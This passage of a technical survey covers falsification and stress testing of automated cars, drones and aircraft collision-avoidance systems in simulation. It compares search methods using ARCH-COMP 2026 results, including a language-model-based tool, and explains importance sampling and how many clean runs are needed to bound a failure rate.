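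Adding parameters lengthens the search and also makes realistic probabilities harder to estimate, because the amount of data needed to estimate how often each combination of values occurs grows steeply with the number of parameters. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) reduces the number of parameters with singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. It describes each recorded scenario with many numbers, then finds the few combinations of them that account for most of the variation. The search varies only those combinations, which an engineer may find harder to interpret than "gap" or "braking" because each one mixes many of the original numbers.

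### Keeping the environment realistic

A search that controls the pedestrians can always cause a collision by walking one of them into the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem at a simulated pedestrian crossing. The search set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors at every time step. In a version with two cars and two pedestrians, no change to the driving software would have prevented most of the failures, because the front car had already stopped well before the crossing when a pedestrian came too close to it.

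The search already used a likelihood model to penalise improbable actions. That wasn't enough, probably because the model penalised each step separately, and no single step of a walk towards a stopped car is improbable.

The researchers then added rules about blame, taken from a framework called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It defines a minimum safe distance from the car in front. With $v_1$ for the speed of the rear car, $v_2$ for that of the front car, and $b$ for the hardest braking either can manage, the distance with no reaction delay is

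$$d = \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2b},$$

or zero if the front car is faster. At 30 and 20 metres per second, with the study's value for $b$ of 6.9 metres per second squared, $d$ is about 36 metres. A similar formula covers sideways distance. Once both distances are too short, each party must respond in a prescribed way, mainly by braking, and a party that does so is not to blame even if they collide. The new search counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run.

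Without the rules, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With them, the car behaved improperly at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and in most of those runs it did so for over a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, which gives an engineer something to fix. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applies the same idea to traffic. A simulated attacking car earns a reward when the tested car causes a crash and a penalty when the attacker is to blame.

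Filtering by blame can remove too much. Zhong and colleagues argue that an automated car should also escape avoidable accidents that others cause, and a search that ignores those accidents can't test whether it does. Under Regulation 157, the standard is instead whether a skilled and attentive human could have prevented the crash. One of its driver models starts to brake 0.6 seconds after a collision is less than two seconds away, then builds up to a deceleration of 7.59 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes this way while closing on another car at 10 metres per second needs about 15 metres to avoid hitting it. A cut-in at 12 metres would therefore count as unpreventable and one at 18 metres as a fair test, whoever was to blame. This seems the better filter for cut-ins, although it leaves out any crash that only faster-than-human reactions could prevent.

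A third way to restrict the parameters is to draw them from recorded driving. But ordinary driving contains few emergencies. The motorway recordings that de Gelder and Op den Camp used contained no collisions or near-collisions, so they had to shorten the distances between cars artificially to produce any crashes. Built-in rules can also exclude real dangers. RoadLogic's planning rules don't let a vehicle stop once it has set off, so its plans can't include a driver who overtakes and then brakes to a standstill.

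### Signs of a badly chosen space

If every test fails, the ranges probably leave the system no way to succeed. This would happen in the cut-in scenario if the gap were always under 10 metres and the other car always much slower, since even the skilled driver needs 15 metres. A badly written requirement can also make every test fail.

If no test fails, the system may be safe or the ranges may be too narrow. ARCH-COMP includes a steam condenser model whose input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and no tool found a violation of its requirement in 2026. Widening the ranges until something fails would at least show that the set-up can detect a failure.

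Failures that all lie at the edge of a range suggest that more lie beyond it. If the cut-in led to failures only when the other car braked at close to 4 metres per second squared, the tester should extend the range, because real cars can brake harder. There is no reason to extend a range past a physical limit, such as full throttle in the example of the simulated car that broke its speed limit.

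## Searching for failures and comparing the search methods

Once a tester has a requirement and a parameter space, they must choose which points in the space to simulate. Researchers usually compare search methods by how many simulations they need to find a first failure, since one run of a detailed simulator can take minutes or hours. The methods also differ in what they need from the simulator. Some need only a score at the end of each run, while others have to read the state of the simulated world partway through a run or restart the run from that point.

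### Random sampling

The simplest method is to draw every parameter at random from its range, simulate, and repeat, as in the junction study. It only requires knowing whether each run failed, and many computers can share the work because no run depends on another. If a share $p$ of the parameter space leads to failure, the first failure takes $1/p$ simulations on average, and the probability that $N$ simulations all miss is $(1-p)^N$. The average is 100 runs if 1% of the space leads to failure, and 10,000 if 0.01% does. At 30 seconds per run, 10,000 runs take about three and a half days.

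The number of parameters doesn't appear in these formulas, but it matters indirectly because a failure that needs many parameters to take particular values occupies a small share of the space. If a failure occurs only when each of eight parameters lies in a particular third of its range, on average one draw in 6,561 will produce it.

### Following the robustness downhill

Random sampling makes no use of earlier runs, even one that came close to breaking the requirement. Simulated annealing is one of the simplest methods that does. This version allows 1,500 simulations:

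```
x = random inputs
r = robustness of simulate(x)
simulations = 1

while r >= 0 and simulations < 1500:
    x_new = x with a small random change
    r_new = robustness of simulate(x_new)
    simulations = simulations + 1
    if r_new < r or random(0, 1) < exp(-β · (r_new - r)):
        x, r = x_new, r_new

if r < 0: return x as a counterexample
otherwise: report that no failure was found
```

The program always keeps a change that lowers robustness. It sometimes keeps a change that raises robustness, because the search may have to pass through safer runs to reach a failure. The number β sets how often this happens. A change that raises robustness by 10 has a 37% chance of being kept when β is 0.1, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance when β is 1. A search usually starts with a low β and raises it over time.

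Evolutionary methods work with a population of inputs. A genetic algorithm combines inputs that gave low robustness, for example by joining the start of one throttle signal to the end of another, and then changes a few values at random. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution. It then moves the centre towards the draws with the lowest robustness and stretches the distribution in the directions that lowered robustness. If high throttle and light braking lower robustness together, later draws tend to combine them.

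Annealing and evolutionary methods need only a single robustness score from each run, so they work even when the simulator's state is unavailable or confidential. They break down when the score doesn't show which changes to the input bring the run closer to failure. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of rules about gear changes. Because gears are whole numbers, robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and most small changes to the input leave it unchanged. A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the run safer although a failure exists elsewhere.

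### Bayesian optimisation

When each simulation is slow, it is worth using some computing time to choose the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested input, the model gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty. Suppose it predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 1 for one input, and 12 with a standard deviation of 10 for another. The second is the better one to simulate, because a failure there would be only 1.2 standard deviations from the prediction, compared with 5 for the first.

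Bayesian optimisation needs only a score from each run, and it can handle simulators that give different results for the same input. Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters or many data points. One remedy in their survey uses a coarse model for the whole space and finer models for promising regions, and moves to a new region when results in the current one stop improving.

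*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) uses Gaussian processes to find failures and map where they occur in the parameter space. The algorithm splits the space into smaller regions, fits a separate model in each, and keeps splitting and sampling to enclose the failing inputs. It also estimates the share of the space that fails, with upper and lower bounds.

### Building a run step by step

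The methods above choose all the inputs before a run starts, which means searching an enormous space when a disturbance can change at every moment. Rapidly exploring random trees (RRT), a technique from robot motion planning, build runs in short pieces instead. In the cut-in scenario, a state would consist of the positions and speeds of the two cars. The tree begins with the starting state and grows in rounds:

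1. Pick a target state at random.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. Choose a disturbance that should move the simulation from that state towards the target, such as harder braking by the other car.
4. Simulate one short step with that disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree.

The search ends when the tree contains a failure or the tester's budget runs out. Many runs share a beginning, which saves work, and the tree shows which parts of the state space the search has covered.

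RRT needs more from the simulator than the other methods. The program must read the state and either restore it later or replay the run exactly, which is difficult if the simulator has its own randomness. "Nearest" is also hard to define. Two states may have the cars in similar positions but at such different speeds that no disturbance leads from one to the other. According to Corso and colleagues, RRT can perform poorly when only a small part of the state space is reachable, and long runs may need enormous trees. One variant starts from a collision and works backwards in time. It was better at finding rare failures in an adaptive cruise control system, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state.

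Reinforcement learning also works step by step, but it produces a policy, a function that takes the current state and returns the next disturbance. The program runs many simulations and adjusts the policy to increase a reward that is higher for runs closer to failure. Adaptive stress testing often uses this method. The simulator only has to reset and move forward in steps, and the method still works when the environment is random. The main drawbacks are the number of simulations it needs and that training can be unstable.

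When the reward comes only at the end of a run, it is hard to tell which earlier disturbances mattered. CRLFal, a new tool in the 2026 ARCH-COMP contest, therefore calculates a reward after each step, based on how much the current behaviour contributes to breaking the requirement.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is an approximation of the simulator that is faster to run. ARIsTEO, another contest tool, uses one because it is meant for models that take hours per simulation. It runs the original model once and fits a simple formula that predicts the next outputs from recent inputs and outputs. It then searches for an input for which the formula predicts a failure, and tests that input on the original model. If the original model passes, ARIsTEO adds that run to its data, refits the formula and searches again.

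Other tools use different imitations. FlexiFal trains a decision tree that predicts robustness from the inputs. FalCAuN learns an automaton, a diagram of discrete states and the transitions between them. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) notes that an optimiser that finds no failure gives the tester little information. A learned automaton is still useful in that case, because the tester can check other requirements against it.

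A false alarm from a surrogate wastes one run of the original. A wrong prediction that a region is safe is harder to notice, because the search may never simulate anything there.

### The 2026 contest

Eight tools entered the falsification category of ARCH-COMP in 2026. Each team ran its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submitted the inputs that had caused failures. The organisers' program then checked whether the inputs were within the permitted ranges and broke the requirement, though it didn't yet support every model.

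The table shows four requirements from the results that Khandait and colleagues report, all for the same simulated car with constrained inputs:

- AT1: the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds.
- AT2: the engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for the first 10 seconds.
- AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8.
- AT54: whenever the car shifts into fourth gear, it stays there for at least 2.5 seconds.

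Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, then the average number of simulations in those attempts. FalCAuN is missing because it doesn't support constrained inputs.

| Tool | Search method | AT1 | AT2 | AT6b | AT54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random sampling | 0 | 10; 19 | 10; 472 | 10; 48 |
| ARIsTEO | Surrogate formula | 0 | 10; 22 | 4; 982 | 10; 31 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 0 | 10; 83 | 9; 294 | 10; 119 |
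| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10; 31 | 10; 21 | 10; 53 | 10; 23 |
| FlexiFal | Decision-tree surrogate | no result | 10; 64 | 10; 265 | 10; 103 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the formula, with CMA-ES | 8; 473 | 7; 52 | 10; 252 | 10; 40 |
| GLLMPro | Language model (GPT-5) | 10; 1 | 10; 1 | 9; 317 | 10; 161 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5; 1,132 | 10; 14 | 6; 782 | 10; 37 |

On AT1, random sampling found no failures in 15,000 simulations. Throttle and brake can each change every five seconds, so four values of each affect the first 20 seconds. Nearly all eight must favour high speed for the car to break the speed limit, because even full throttle without braking exceeds it only slightly. Part-X found a failure in all ten attempts and estimated, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.056% of the input space leads to failure. Even at 0.056%, random sampling would need about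 1,800 simulations on average to find a failure, which is more than the number allowed in one attempt.

The true share is probably smaller. If 0.056% of inputs failed, the chance of all ten attempts missing would be only about 1 in 4,300. The 15,000 misses alone suggest, at the same level of confidence, that less than 0.02% of inputs fail. Some of the Part-X bounds are also plainly wrong. For the rule about second gear, Part-X reported a failing share of zero, although both it and random sampling had found inputs that broke the rule in all ten attempts.

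ATheNA's simulated annealing never found a violation of AT1, even though an extra hand-written score guided the search towards high throttle and light braking.

AT2 is much easier to falsify. Random sampling falsified it in every attempt and used fewer simulations on average than ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal and FlexiFal, while ForeSee failed in three attempts. The averages of 14, 19, 21 and 22 are too close to rank the tools, because chance can easily shift an average over ten attempts by six or more.

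On AT6b, random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts, while Bayesian optimisation succeeded in six and ARIsTEO in four. The scale problem is a likely reason, since the formula combines engine speed with car speed. ForeSee, which is designed to avoid that problem, succeeded every time with about half as many simulations as random sampling. CRLFal, which uses step-by-step rewards, needed 53 simulations.

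These numbers aren't comparable enough for a finer ranking. The averages leave out failed attempts, so a tool that fails on the hard cases can look fast. The Bayesian entry in the table split one budget of 1,500 simulations across all of a model's requirements, and its results date from 2025. ATheNA's team studied each model to write its hints, and FlexiFal's team chose some settings by trial and error. The organisers concluded that no tool was clearly better than all the others and named no winner. They advise engineers to choose according to their own needs.

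### Do familiar benchmarks favour a language model?

GLLMPro sends GPT-5 the formula, a description of the inputs and the robustness of earlier runs, then asks for up to eight new inputs at a time. A filter removes invalid and repeated suggestions before they count towards the budget. In all ten attempts on AT1, the first input GLLMPro simulated broke the requirement.

That is impressive compared with random sampling, the contest's only baseline, but an engineer trying to make a car exceed a speed limit would also start with full throttle and no brake. A second baseline that first tried every input at its minimum or maximum would show how much of the gain comes from the language model.

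Other methods can also find this failure quickly. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that FReaK, a surrogate tool, found a violation of AT1 in all ten attempts, after 4.5 simulations on average. FReaK fits a linear model to the runs so far, and a solver then calculates which input gives that model the lowest robustness. It had the best results of 2025 on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used for comparison, but it didn't enter the competition in 2026.

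Signal names help a language model find failures. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 nano on AT1 with free inputs. When the prompt gave only numbered inputs, their ranges and the robustness of earlier runs, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. It succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average, when the prompt included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake". A different, open-source model reasoned briefly that it needed high throttle and low brake to exceed 120.

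The model may be using general knowledge of how cars work, which would help on any system with informative names, or this benchmark may have been in its training data. The formulas have been public for years, and the contest reports include ATheNA's hints, which for AT1 amount to the solution. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because hiding the names and the formula removes both advantages.

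Results on the other requirements suggest that memory isn't the main cause. AT54 is as public as AT1, but GLLMPro needed 161 simulations to break it, over three times as many as random sampling. With free inputs, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave three models ten attempts each at AT54, with up to 100 simulations per attempt. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano never broke it, and a small open-source model broke it once. Random sampling broke a requirement for a magnet controller every time, after about 39 simulations, but GPT-5 mini broke it in only one of ten attempts. The language models do best when everyday knowledge suggests an extreme input, and worse when the failure depends on exact timing or on controller details missing from the prompt.

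Names don't explain every success either. On another magnet requirement, GPT-5 nano found a failure in its first simulation in all ten attempts, even with the names and formula hidden. FReaK, the best contest tool on that requirement in 2025, needed 192 simulations on average. Perhaps language models tend to suggest simple inputs, such as constant or extreme values, and these happen to cause many failures in the benchmarks.

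A fairer test would use models that are new to everyone and have uninformative names. ARCH-COMP came close to this in 2025 by adding five synthetic benchmarks. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes them as recurrent neural networks, each trained on artificial data designed around one requirement. Their output signals are named b, b1 and b2, so everyday knowledge is of little use. No tool falsified the second benchmark in 2025 or 2026.

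A search method that needs fewer simulations isn't always faster. In the experiments by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, one round on the car model took an average of 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort and 4.4 seconds with a small open-source model. In 82 seconds, random sampling can test about 800 inputs if each simulation takes a tenth of a second, but if each takes an hour, the 82 seconds add little to the total time.

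### Results from driving and drone simulators

The contest models are small, with a few inputs and outputs. Simulators for complete driving or flight software are slower and have far more state. Two recent studies reduce the computation needed by simulating less.

In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, Sayom and Garcia (2025) built a surrogate for one requirement, that a drone's parachute must open within a set time if the battery runs low in flight. The control software contained a known fault that blocked the parachute outside a permitted range of altitudes. The surrogate kept only two flight modes, normal navigation and parachute descent, and two quantities, battery level and altitude. It ran in under half a second, while a full simulation that showed the fault took 24.7 seconds.

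At those speeds, 200 runs take less than two minutes instead of 82 minutes. The search found 80 failures in 200 runs of the faulty controller and none in 200 runs of a corrected one. The failures clustered when the battery was low and the drone was too high or too low, which points to the faulty check.

Unlike ARIsTEO, this method needs access to the control software, because someone has to decide which parts can affect the requirement. The researchers already knew where the fault was and left out the modes that didn't involve it. On an unfamiliar system, the same step could remove the code that contains the fault. There is also little evidence that the surrogate behaves like the original, beyond the same failure appearing in both. The study covers one drone, one requirement and one fault.

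*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) keeps the full simulator but runs only the parts of a drive that look risky. Its tool, Foresee, is unrelated to the contest's ForeSee. It starts with a drive that had no failure and identifies the vehicles and pedestrians that came close to the tested car or crossed its path. It also checks whether small changes in the car's speed or turning would have brought them dangerously close. The tool ranks these moments by risk and extracts a clip of a few seconds around each of the riskiest. It then makes four variations of each clip by replacing the nearest road user with another of the same kind, such as a faster car, or by changing its steering.

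The Foresee experiments used two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per drive, Foresee found an average of 94 collisions for InterFuser. Choosing the moments at random found 33, and SelfOracle, an earlier predictor that looks for unfamiliar camera images, found 65. For Transfuser, Foresee found 28, random choice 21 and SelfOracle 23, so the prediction helped much less.

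Foresee also missed most of the collisions. An exhaustive search, which made a clip around every second of InterFuser's drives and took 43 days of computing, found 233, so Foresee's 94 amount to about 40%. The exhaustive search's clips overlap, so it may have counted some near misses more than once, and Foresee's real share may be higher. The tested car may also not be at fault in some of the collisions. Foresee draws the new steering value at random from the simulator's full range, so another car may have swerved into the tested one, leaving it no time to react.

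### Choosing a method

A sensible first step with any simulator is to try extreme input values and as many random runs as the budget comfortably allows. This is enough to violate an easy requirement like AT2, and it gives a baseline for judging more elaborate methods. The table lists what to try next. In it, "few" parameters means roughly ten or fewer, though there is no sharp limit.

| Cost of one run | Parameters | Access to the simulator | Method to try | Where it breaks down |
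|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less | Few or dozens | Final score only | CMA-ES or simulated annealing | Flat scores, local minima, signals on different scales |
| Minutes or hours | Few | Final score only | Bayesian optimisation | Many parameters or many runs |
| Minutes or hours | Few or dozens | Output signals | Surrogate fitted to earlier runs | Failures in regions that the surrogate wrongly treats as safe |
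| Minutes or hours | Few or dozens | Final score, with meaningful signal names | Language model | Failures that depend on exact timing or hidden details |
| Seconds or less | New values at every step | Can read the state and advance step by step | Reinforcement learning | Too few runs for training |
| Seconds or less | New values at every step | Can read the state and restore or replay it exactly | RRT | Randomness, long runs, states that are hard to reach |
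| Minutes | Many, but few affect the requirement | Control software | Surrogate for one requirement | Faults in the parts left out |
| Minutes | Other road users' behaviour | Can recreate a scene from partway through a run | Short clips around near misses | Failures that don't begin with a near miss |

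## Estimating how likely failures are and when to stop

Some counterexamples are too improbable to matter. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment, which few drivers ever do. To separate such cases from the ones that matter, a tester needs a disturbance model, the $p$ of the first section.

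### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by treating a test as a series of decisions. At each time step the search picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a turn by another pilot. The simulator moves from state $s_t$ to the next state, and the search receives a reward:

$$
R = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \end{cases}
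$$

Here $R_E$ is a constant, zero or higher, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. The search tries to maximise the total. (Corso and colleagues print the rule as a cost to be minimised but leave the sign of the logarithm unchanged. Read literally, their version favours the least likely disturbances.)

The reward uses logarithms because the probabilities of successive disturbances multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose each disturbance follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A disturbance of size $x$ then contributes $-x^2/2$ to the reward, plus a constant that is the same at every step. Ten disturbances of size 1 lower the total by 5 points, and a single one of size 4 lowers it by 8. If both cause a failure in runs of equal length, the ten small ones score higher because they are about 20 times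 more likely ($e^3$). The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large, or the search will return a likely run in which nothing goes wrong.

In the ACAS X tests from the first section, Lee and colleagues could control only the simulator's random seeds, so the search picked a seed at each step. A given seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, so replaying a sequence of seeds returns the simulator to an earlier point. From there, Monte Carlo tree search reuses a seed that has led to high rewards, tries one it has rarely used, or draws a new one.

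### Near misses between aircraft

These tests used a prototype of ACAS X that told pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision might be 20 to 40 seconds away. Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations for two aircraft from a statistical model based on radar data from US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how they flew otherwise. With 2,000 iterations per starting situation, it found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. Random sampling found none, given the same computing time.

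The 18% is the share of starting situations from which a program searching for a way to cause a near miss found one, so it is not a failure probability. In separate tests of a later prototype, with almost six million encounters from the same traffic model, the probability of a near miss was about 0.00017.

In several of the near misses, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilots reacted. In one, the pilot told to climb was by then underneath the other aircraft and climbed towards it. Other cases required a pilot to first do the opposite of the advisory, or to dive suddenly at a passing plane. The researchers judged these extremely unlikely in practice. "Most likely failure" means only the most likely one the search found from a given start, and for a system this safe it may still be very improbable.

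A search of ACAS X encounters with three aircraft found near misses in 25 of 100 starting situations, and some of these exposed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed them all to fly at the same climb rate, so they kept getting closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

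Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side on the same seeds and rewarded runs in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations in each direction, the search found 28 near misses that only ACAS X had and 39 that only TCAS had. Some of the ACAS X near misses happened because it alerts later, which reduces unnecessary warnings but can leave pilots too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. An engineer can't remove that weakness without adding alerts, and has to weigh the extra alerts against how often such encounters occur.

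The researchers report a probability density for each near miss they describe, such as $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the altitude crossing above. These numbers can help rank failures, but they aren't probabilities and don't show how often a near miss will happen. The most likely failure path may also account for little of the total risk if thousands of slightly less likely paths fail in some other way. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, therefore sample a varied set of failures, each with probability proportional to its likelihood times $e^J$, where $J$ measures how bad the outcome is. Their faster version needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each disturbance alters the outcome, which a strict black box can't do.

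### Stress-testing a language model that drives

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied the method to language models that drive a simulated car. The model receives a description of the traffic and outputs an action, such as accelerating or merging left. The search freezes one moment of the drive and changes the prompt. It can hide the cars' speeds or positions, add sensor noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, or specify a cautious or aggressive style. These changes combine into 240 settings. The search samples the model five times under each setting it visits, and in the main version the reward rises as the outputs differ more.

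In near-complete searches of 20 traffic situations with three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B gave more than two different actions in about 60% of the settings, Dolphin 3.0 8B in 52% and Qwen 3.0 8B in 24%. It is a bad sign when a model may either brake or accelerate in the same situation, though inconsistent actions don't necessarily lead to a crash.

The evidence that the search helps is weaker. Searches limited to 60 settings found high disagreement in 61 to 63% of them for Llama and 20% for Qwen, about what picking 60 settings at random would have found. The reward also contains no log-probability, so the search doesn't favor likely failures. It treats losing all speed readings as no less likely than losing the lane data, although the researchers note that a tester could add a penalty for rare sensor failures.

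### Importance sampling

A regulator who wants a failure rate can't get it from a search that steers towards failure, unless the tester corrects for the steering. Importance sampling makes that correction. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the change. The derivation multiplies and divides by $q$:

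$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbb{1}\{\text{fail}\}\, p(x)\, dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{\text{fail}\}\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$, so $N$ simulations give the estimate

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q .$$

This works for any $q$ that can produce every failure that $p$ can.

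If a system fails whenever a single standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, its failure probability is about 0.00003. With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate after $N$ runs is about $\sqrt{(1-P_{\text{fail}})/(N P_{\text{fail}})}$, so reaching a 10% error takes about 3.2 million runs, of which roughly 100 fail.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead. About half the runs fail, and the weight of each failure is

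$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x} .$$

A failure at 4.1 counts as 0.00022 of a failure and one at 5 as 0.000006. The average square of these weighted results, counting safe runs as zero, is $e^{16} \cdot P(Z > 8) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9}$, where $Z$ is standard normal. That is 5.5 times $P_{\text{fail}}^2$, so the relative variance per run is $5.5 - 1 = 4.5$, and a 10% error requires about $4.5 / 0.1^2 = 450$ runs.

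The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails below −4, which doubles the true probability. Draws centred on 4 land below −4 less than once in a thousand trillion runs, so the estimate would settle at half the true value, and its reported error would still be about 10%. Corso and colleagues describe warning signs of a poor $q$, such as a few very large weights, but none would appear here because the sample would contain none of the missing failures.

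In principle, the best $q$ is $p$ restricted to the failures and divided by $P_{\text{fail}}$. It would give the exact answer from one run, but the tester would already have to know $P_{\text{fail}}$. The cross-entropy method approximates this $q$ in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch, keeps the share that came closest to failing (usually 1% to 20%), and fits $q$ to those draws.

Multilevel splitting doesn't require choosing a formula for $q$ and works better with many parameters. It breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. In the normal example, 10% of draws exceed 1.28, 10% of those exceed 2.33, and the next two levels are 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the draws beyond 3.72 also exceed 4, and $0.1^4 \times 0.32$ gives 0.00003 again. At each level, the method copies the surviving draws and changes them slightly at random to get enough new ones.

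### Failure rates for driving software

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving systems. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with five other cars, whose behaviour they learned from traffic video. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. For a system that steered by laser scanner, 100,000 plain runs gave an estimated probability of a dangerous run of 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14 in a million. The same number of importance-sampling runs gave the same estimate, with a standard error of 9 in a million.

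That comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations used to learn $q$. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have reduced the standard error to about 5. The method looks better on the camera-based system, where learning $q$ took only 20,000 simulations. With 50,000 further runs, the standard error at the strictest threshold was 18 in a million, compared with 46 for plain sampling.

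Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced the testing needed by much more in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, the surrounding cars drive normally nearly all the time, and a neural network determines when one of them makes a dangerous move. The network learns nothing about crashes from most moments of driving, so the researchers deleted those moments from the training data. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

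On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in about 1 in 6 million runs with normal traffic and 1 in 310 runs with adversarial traffic. After reweighting, the adversarial runs gave the same crash rate as the normal runs, within the precision of the tests. Reaching the same precision took 190 million normal runs or about 91,000 adversarial runs. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash rate in their own model of normal traffic.

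Researchers have since moved to commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a self-driving truck system with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model that learns to generate failures. Both methods found failures where plain sampling had found none. The study then looks for sensor noise patterns shared by many failures and for the time steps that most influenced the outcome, which gives engineers a starting point for repairs.

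*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn where failures lie, then samples there. In a cruise-control example with a true failure probability of 0.00845, taking ten times as many samples cut the error almost tenfold, compared with about threefold for plain sampling. In a drone example, though, the learned region missed some failures, which can make the estimate too low.

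### How many clean runs are enough

A tester who has seen no failures in $N$ independent runs and wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p_0$ can reuse the formula for random sampling. The chance that every run passes, $(1-p_0)^N$, must be 5% or less:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

For a rate below one in a thousand, that is 2,995 runs.

The survey by Corso and colleagues gives another rule, Hoeffding's inequality. For a tester who has seen no failures it reads

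$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2},$$

and it demands about 1.8 million runs for the same claim. It is so much more demanding because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and makes no use of the fact that rare failures vary little from one sample to the next. The required number grows with $1/p_0^2$ instead of $1/p_0$. For a rate of one in a million, the exact rule needs 3 million runs and Hoeffding's needs 1.8 trillion. There is no reason to use it when the exact calculation is this easy.

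A Bayesian version starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it after each run. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the tester needs 2,994 clean runs, almost the same as in the non-Bayesian version. A prior equivalent to 1,000 earlier clean runs would cut that to 1,994, but it is justified only if those runs are evidence about the current software.

A system that meets the target can still be likely to fail a test that requires 3,000 clean runs. One that fails on average once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing. A 90% chance of passing requires a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. A tester may instead plan to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 4,740 runs.

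These numbers assume that the runs are random draws from $p$ and that the tester sets the plan in advance. Runs from simulated annealing or adaptive stress testing don't qualify, because each depends on earlier results. A tester who repairs the software after a failure has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

### Measuring coverage

Without a disturbance model, a tester can still ask how thoroughly the tests fill the parameter space. Corso and colleagues describe two measures.

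Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space without containing a test. In the cut-in scenario, ten evenly spaced gaps between 5 and 60 metres leave a dispersion of about 3 metres, so every possible gap is within 3 metres of one that the tester tried. With many parameters, dispersion is hard to compute, and a single empty corner can dominate it. A more practical version lays a grid with spacing $\delta$ over the space and takes the distance $d_j$ from each of its $n$ points to the nearest test:

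$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}$$

A score of 1 means there is a test at every grid point, so a coarse grid makes a perfect score easy to reach.

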